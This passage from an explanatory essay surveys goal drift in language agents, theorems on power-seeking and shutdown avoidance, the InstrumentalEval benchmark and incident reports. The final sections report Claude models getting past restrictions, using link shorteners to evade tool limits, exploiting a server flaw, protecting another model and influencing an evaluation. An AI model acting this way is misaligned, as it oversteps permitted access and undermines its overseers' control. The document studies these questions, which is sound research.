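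The prompt could explain part of this. It described keys and doors even when the grid had no door, and its worked example included both. It also told the model to pick up the key before trying to open the door. A model that overlooked the second half of that instruction might treat the key as compulsory. But the prompt also told the model to go to the key first if a door blocked its path, and to take as few steps as possible. The model left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, so it can't have consistently misread the instruction. Arghal and colleagues suspect that associations from training, such as the role of keys in games, sometimes compete with the goal in the prompt. They could test this by removing the text about keys, or by keeping the rules the same and replacing the key with an object with an invented name.

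### Temporary goals that last too long

Language agents sometimes have to pursue a subgoal for many steps and then stop. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Its instructions were to maximize profits first, as a temporary step, and to return to the main goal when the fund met a set condition, such as reaching a certain size. The agent had to check the condition itself. Once the condition was met, it had ten more trading periods to buy low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it had accumulated.

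*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The researchers measured it with two scores, both of which compared the tested agent with one that had pursued the main goal from the start. The first score measured how much less of its budget the tested agent invested in suitable stocks. If the comparison agent invested 80% and the tested agent 60%, the score was 0.2. The second score measured how many unsuitable stocks the tested agent failed to sell.

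All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, and even after 64 periods, or more than 90,000 tokens, it kept only a few of the old stocks it should have sold. Failing to sell old stocks was generally a larger problem than buying the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the temporary phase got longer. The researchers found evidence that the growing complexity of the portfolios wasn't the only reason.

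The models' weights didn't change during these runs, so a longer temporary phase can't have trained them to value profit. The effect must have come through the text in their context. Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for it:

1. The agent might lose track of its main goal because the instruction is far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone explains little.
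2. The agent might copy its own earlier behaviour. They replaced its responses during the temporary phase with random text. Drift increased with the number of these responses, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected.
3. Some agents might be better at reminding themselves of the main goal during the temporary phase. The researchers had GPT-4o mini continue from temporary phases recorded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own temporary phases, while Sonnet no longer invested all its new money correctly. But most of these differences weren't statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained.

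The second test supports the idea that agents copy patterns in their context. However, an agent that copies random text can't call its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit. Most correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and reversed the goals, making emissions reduction temporary and profit the main goal. The newer models consistently recognized when the temporary phase was over. Most then returned to the main goal with little drift, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble.

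The results were worse when a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had completed the temporary phase and drifted for ten more periods. After a 32-period phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten periods. The other models usually stated the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. Most of them drifted less after a 16-period phase. A model can therefore continue another model's mistake simply because it is in the context.

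In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 periods, and then the researchers changed the original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The two models that kept pursuing profit may not have detected the change, since no new message announced it.

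Unclear instructions explained some of the drift. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, only one of which stated that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. With the clearer prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but most other models improved slightly or not at all. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. That task had fewer possible actions, and a wrong order was probably easier to correct than a portfolio built up over many periods.

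### Distinguishing a learned value from a habit or a misreading

When an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful, it may have learned to value the subgoal, it may be repeating a pattern in its context, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. Changing a learned value would require further training, but the repetition might stop if the harness cleared the agent's context, and a clearer prompt could correct a misunderstanding.

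Three tests on the same agent could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the agent has needed keys for several tasks in a row, and the next task has a key but no door.

| Change | If the agent values keys | If it is repeating a pattern | If it misread its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the key is useless | Still goes for the key | Probably still goes for the key | Stops |
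| Remove the earlier tasks from its context | Still goes for the key | Stops | Still goes for the key |
| Move the key so that reaching it takes a new and longer route | Takes the new route, unless the cost is too high | Repeats its old moves or ignores the key | Takes the new route |

The explanations can overlap. An agent might repeat the pattern "find the key" instead of a particular series of moves, in which case it would also take the new route. The second test is therefore the best way to identify a habit. Pretraining also complicates the tests, because the word "key" alone may trigger an association even in an empty context. An invented object would avoid this.

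The investment experiments already include rough versions of the first two tests. Removing the record of the temporary phase greatly reduced drift, which suggests a habit. GPT-5-mini also improved with a clearer prompt, which suggests a misunderstanding. The key experiments haven't ruled out any of the three explanations, so the evidence that language agents come to value a subgoal for its own sake is still weak.

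These experiments weren't well suited to finding such a value because none of them trained a model with a reward for the subgoal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that maximize a faulty reward, so a fair test would need to include that training. Researchers could train three copies of a language agent on tasks where a milestone is always useful. One copy would receive only the outcome reward, one would also receive a milestone bonus that it could keep, and one would receive a potential-based bonus through an algorithm that assigns credit turn by turn. All three would then face tasks where the milestone is useless, with clear instructions and an empty context.

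If only the copy that kept its bonus still pursued the milestone, the faulty reward would be the likely cause. If all three copies did, goal misgeneralization would be more likely, since the milestone was useful in every training task. Testing the model before this training would show whether it already had the tendency from pretraining.

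## Subgoals that serve many goals and the prediction of power-seeking

Some subgoals help with so many tasks that pursuing them is seldom a mistake. In the key-and-door maze, the agent needs the key to reach any goal behind the door. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will share some subgoals of this kind. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed several, including staying in operation, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources. If they are right, people can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its terminal goal, and some of that behaviour would conflict with human control.

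Discovery algorithms already search for subgoals that serve many tasks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the bottlenecks that Q-Cut finds as convergently instrumental. The paper's theorems are about power, which is a different property of a state.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the average value an agent could achieve from it, taken over many possible goals. They draw a reward function at random, work out the best return the agent could get from the state, and average over the draws. They also subtract the reward for the present state, which the agent can't affect, and rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

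Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V\*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for that reward function, and E is the average over the draws.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a junction with three end states, and the right branch leads to just one. All four end states are equally far away, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it enters, collecting its reward at every step. The rewards of the end states are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and no other state gives a reward.

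Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies on the left three times in four. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the expected best reward is 0.75 on the left and 0.5 on the right. These are also the powers of the junction and the passage. (The match between "three times in four" and 0.75 is a coincidence. With two end states on the right, the best would lie on the left three times in five, but the junction's power would still be 0.75.)

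The result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the left branch is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove their results with a similar argument. Suppose the larger branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, and possibly more. Whenever a set of rewards makes the smaller branch best, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the larger branch best. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger branch as the smaller one. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring it.

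Their main theorem applies this to an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. For most reward functions, such an agent ends up in the part of the environment that offers more places to settle. If shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, and staying on gives access to many others, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. For example, in the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

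The result depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the end states on the left are four steps further away than the one on the right. Discounting multiplies their rewards by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, relative to the reward on the right. The left branch is then best for only about 49% of the draws.

A state with high power is also not always worth visiting, because an agent that knows its goal doesn't benefit from options it won't take. In a counterexample from the same paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67, but the second action is best for two-thirds of the reward functions. This can happen when the first action leads to three end states and the second is a shortcut to two of them.

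### Bottlenecks and one-way doors

A bottleneck can have less power than the states around it. Suppose a room with eight states leads through a one-way door to a room with two. The agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in the same room. It can also enter the door from the first room, but from the door it can only move into the second room.

All 16 journeys from the first room to the second pass through the door, and no other state lies partway along a shortest path, so the door has the highest betweenness centrality. But a very patient agent in the first room can settle in any of ten states, which gives it a power of 10/11, or about 0.91. At the door it can settle in only two, and its power is 0.67. The door is an ideal subgoal if every task lies in the second room, but if the best state is equally likely to be any of the ten, the agent should go through the door only one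 time in five.

If the door works in both directions, the difference in power almost disappears for a patient agent, because it can walk back if it is in the wrong room. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move back and forth between two states in single steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' powers differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Similarly, picking up the key in the maze hardly changes a patient agent's power, because it could always pick the key up later. Destroying the key would greatly reduce its power.

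Power therefore matters mainly for choices that an agent can't undo, while bottlenecks also matter for everyday navigation. If a language agent organizes its work around bottlenecks, such as getting a test suite to run, that isn't evidence that it seeks power.

### Agents that get a reward for control

Some designers reward control directly. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence its state a set number of steps later. In an environment without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that many steps. At the junction with three end states, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the passage with only one end state, its empowerment is zero.

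An agent that maximizes empowerment would avoid the one-way door. Looking two steps ahead, it can reach 11 states from the first room, counting the door itself, but only two from the door. It would stay in the first room even if its task were in the second. The designer of such an agent has deliberately turned a means into an end, which can also happen by accident when a reward function is faulty. Turner and colleagues' agents, by contrast, seek power only when it helps them reach something else.

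Turner and colleagues also argue that empowerment is a poor measure of control. It depends on an arbitrary number of steps, and in some environments it keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. It can also give two situations the same score even when one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

The same idea can make an agent helpful if it is rewarded for increasing someone else's control. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the number or variety of states that another agent could reach. In one grid, the other agent had to pass through a door to get an apple, and only the helper could keep the door open, by standing on a switch. The helper received no information about the apple or the other agent's goal. Across three kinds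 of environment, these helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also found cases where having more choice didn't serve the other agent best.

### Trained agents aren't optimal

The theorems about power concern optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalize, but say the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

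They also point out that an agent can have options it could never find. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but that doesn't give a person the power to win it. They therefore define a second version of power, based on the best policy the agent knows for each goal. By this definition, a language agent that doesn't know how to use an administrator account gains little power by obtaining one. As an agent learns more about its environment, its power grows, and it may come to prefer different states.

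Two later theorems come closer to describing trained agents. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the swapping argument from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, including some learned ones. The argument applies to decision-makers that are easy to redirect, meaning that changing their target changes what they do. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramár considered an agent that learns one of the many goals consistent with its training rewards. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

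If the agent never went past the fork during training, the training rewards don't determine which end state its learned goal favours. If the goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, the agent goes left three times in four, as before. But an agent trained to stop whenever a person asks may have learned a goal that favours the single end state on the right. The argument therefore depends on how far training determines the agent's goals in situations it hasn't met. A language model also learns many human ideas about permission and authority in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, so its likely goals are far from random.

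### The cost of getting power

Power may be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He therefore asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do in a particular decision. If the agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, it is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two.

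Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or more stages. The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choices that lead to further choices. To illustrate the last bias, suppose the agent sees ten different prizes, one per day, and must either take that day's prize or wait for the next. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it will take the first only one time in ten.

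For a similar reason, an agent can benefit from keeping its desires. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that would make it choose the first. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has. Gallow reaches a different result because he judges a change of goals by the desires the agent has before the change.

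A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with a round of roulette. An agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will therefore probably play.

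This result depends on counting safety after one round and safety after two as separate outcomes, which the agent might value differently. An agent that cares only about what it does after the game would value them equally and would have good reason to stop at once. The fork example has the same weakness. If the three end states on the left differ only in the colour of a wall, and the agent's goal has nothing to do with colour, all three give the same reward. The agent is then equally likely to go left or right.

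Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent agent. He also warns that an action can become more likely and remain improbable, since an agent with a billion options may favour one of them but still hardly ever choose it.

### When power predicts behaviour

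Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He considers agents that maximize expected utility in decisions with a finite number of steps. He assumes almost nothing about their goals except that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they value. In his definitions, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. "Wider" can have several meanings, and the prediction depends on which one applies:

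| Why option A gives more power than option B | How often an agent with random goals prefers A |
|---|---|
| A allows everything that B does, and more | More often than B |
| A extends B's possibilities in every direction | Almost always |
| A allows everything that B does, and more, after exchanging some outcomes for others | At least as often as B |
| A extends B's possibilities in every direction after such an exchange | More often than B |

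The first two conditions are clear but rare, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict these preferences. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves about 8.3% for each of the others. The table shows what two agents can expect from each option:

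| Agent | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which option an agent would regard as more powerful depends on how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

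The prediction is stronger for an agent with a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any such agent would value absolute power at least as much as anything else it could have. On a scale where its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.5 without absolute power should accept up to a 50% risk of the worst outcome to get it. An agent that expects 0.95 should accept at most a 5% risk. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be little help in understanding agents in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can come close to absolute power and seeking it has serious drawbacks. He also points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

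One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that anyone's suggestion would settle the order, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Most language agents today are far from the cases where this theory most strongly predicts power-seeking. For example, an agent that fixes a bug has a goal chosen by someone else, a limited set of tools, and a task that ends within hours. Extra access may help it finish, but it has little reason to accumulate power for later.

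### What language models write about instrumental goals

In 2025, He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The tested model writes one answer to each scenario, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour. A score of at least 0.5 counts towards the tested model's *instrumental rate*.

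Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (October 2026) ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available reasoning model, for *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. The model's developers had first trained it to imitate example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The table shows some of the versions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the last column shows how often a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same yes-or-no verdict.

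| Stage of training | Instrumental rate (%) | Scenarios out of 76 | Judges agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0 | 19 | 75.0 |
| After preference training | 38.2 | 29 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2 | 26 | 65.8 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 | 35 | 55.3 |
| Step 275 | 38.2 | 29 | 61.8 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 17 | 77.6 |
| Final version | 11.8 | 9 | 88.2 |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%, so reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase it. The peak, at step 200, is weak evidence that early reinforcement learning had any effect. More than half of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The rates just before and after the peak were no higher than the rate after preference training, and the judges agreed on barely more than half of the answers at step 200.

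The fall is better supported. Between the end of imitation and the final version, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three. For the decline in scores, Alparslan and colleagues report p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text for the same two tests. A simple two-sided test on the 16 changed verdicts gives about 0.02, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion much. The average score fell less sharply than the rate, from 0.303 to 0.224. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% in the final version.

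Answer length may explain part of the fall. The researchers stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning often makes a reasoning model write more before it answers. If the final version was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the judge may have had no plan to score. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether the cutoff contributed to the fall.

The prompts may also encourage the behaviour. In one scenario, the model manages a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for any steps that people might not immediately notice. Alparslan and colleagues found that three features of the prompts, including harmful wording, explained about 15% of the variation in scores and didn't seem to account for the fall. But this doesn't show whether a model that described a deceptive plan was seeking power or just answering the question.

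These results hardly test the theorems about power. Writing one answer doesn't give a model more options later, and its training rewarded correct solutions to problems where resources or survival wouldn't help. The results count against the simpler claim that more reinforcement learning always makes a model express more power-seeking, though Alparslan and colleagues limit that conclusion to this model family and benchmark.

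### Agents that work around obstacles

Reports from real use are more relevant because they involve agents that act over many turns. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude got past restrictions or took steps it should not have taken. Across these cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than several security incidents it had reported over the summer.

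In those earlier incidents, Claude acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task.

Most of this looks like an agent pursuing task-bound subgoals. A restriction stood in the way of the agent's task, and getting past it helped with that task. A general drive for power would also lead an agent to collect access it didn't need, or to keep access after the task was over. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, one model stopped when researchers told it clearly that it had no authorization, and another decided for itself that a real company was out of bounds. An agent determined to keep its access would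 have had a reason to continue, although it might also have stopped to avoid attention.

Anthropic had reached a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic noted that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals of its own. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* argues that this isn't very reassuring, because a more powerful model with similar tendencies might consider getting rid of the people who cause the climate crisis if it were told to solve it. A subgoal that serves only the assigned task can still be catastrophic if the task is broad enough.

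Some evidence doesn't fit the task-bound explanation. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. But protecting another model doesn't obviously give an agent more power, so the cases don't establish a general drive for power either.

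A subgoal can also be convergent without being a drive. Restrictions get in the way of many tasks, so getting past them is a subgoal those tasks share, much like a bottleneck. If training rewards successful outcomes and rarely penalizes the method, it could strengthen the habit of getting past restrictions across all of these tasks. The agent would then work around restrictions in new tasks too, without valuing access for its own sake.

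It is hard to separate these explanations using the incident reports, because most of the reports describe cases where extra access was useful. Researchers could offer an agent credentials that are irrelevant to its task and that take a little time to collect. If the agent still collected them in many unrelated tasks, that would be evidence of a general drive. This test will become harder to interpret as tasks get longer, because an agent that runs a business for a year might reasonably expect to need spare credentials later.
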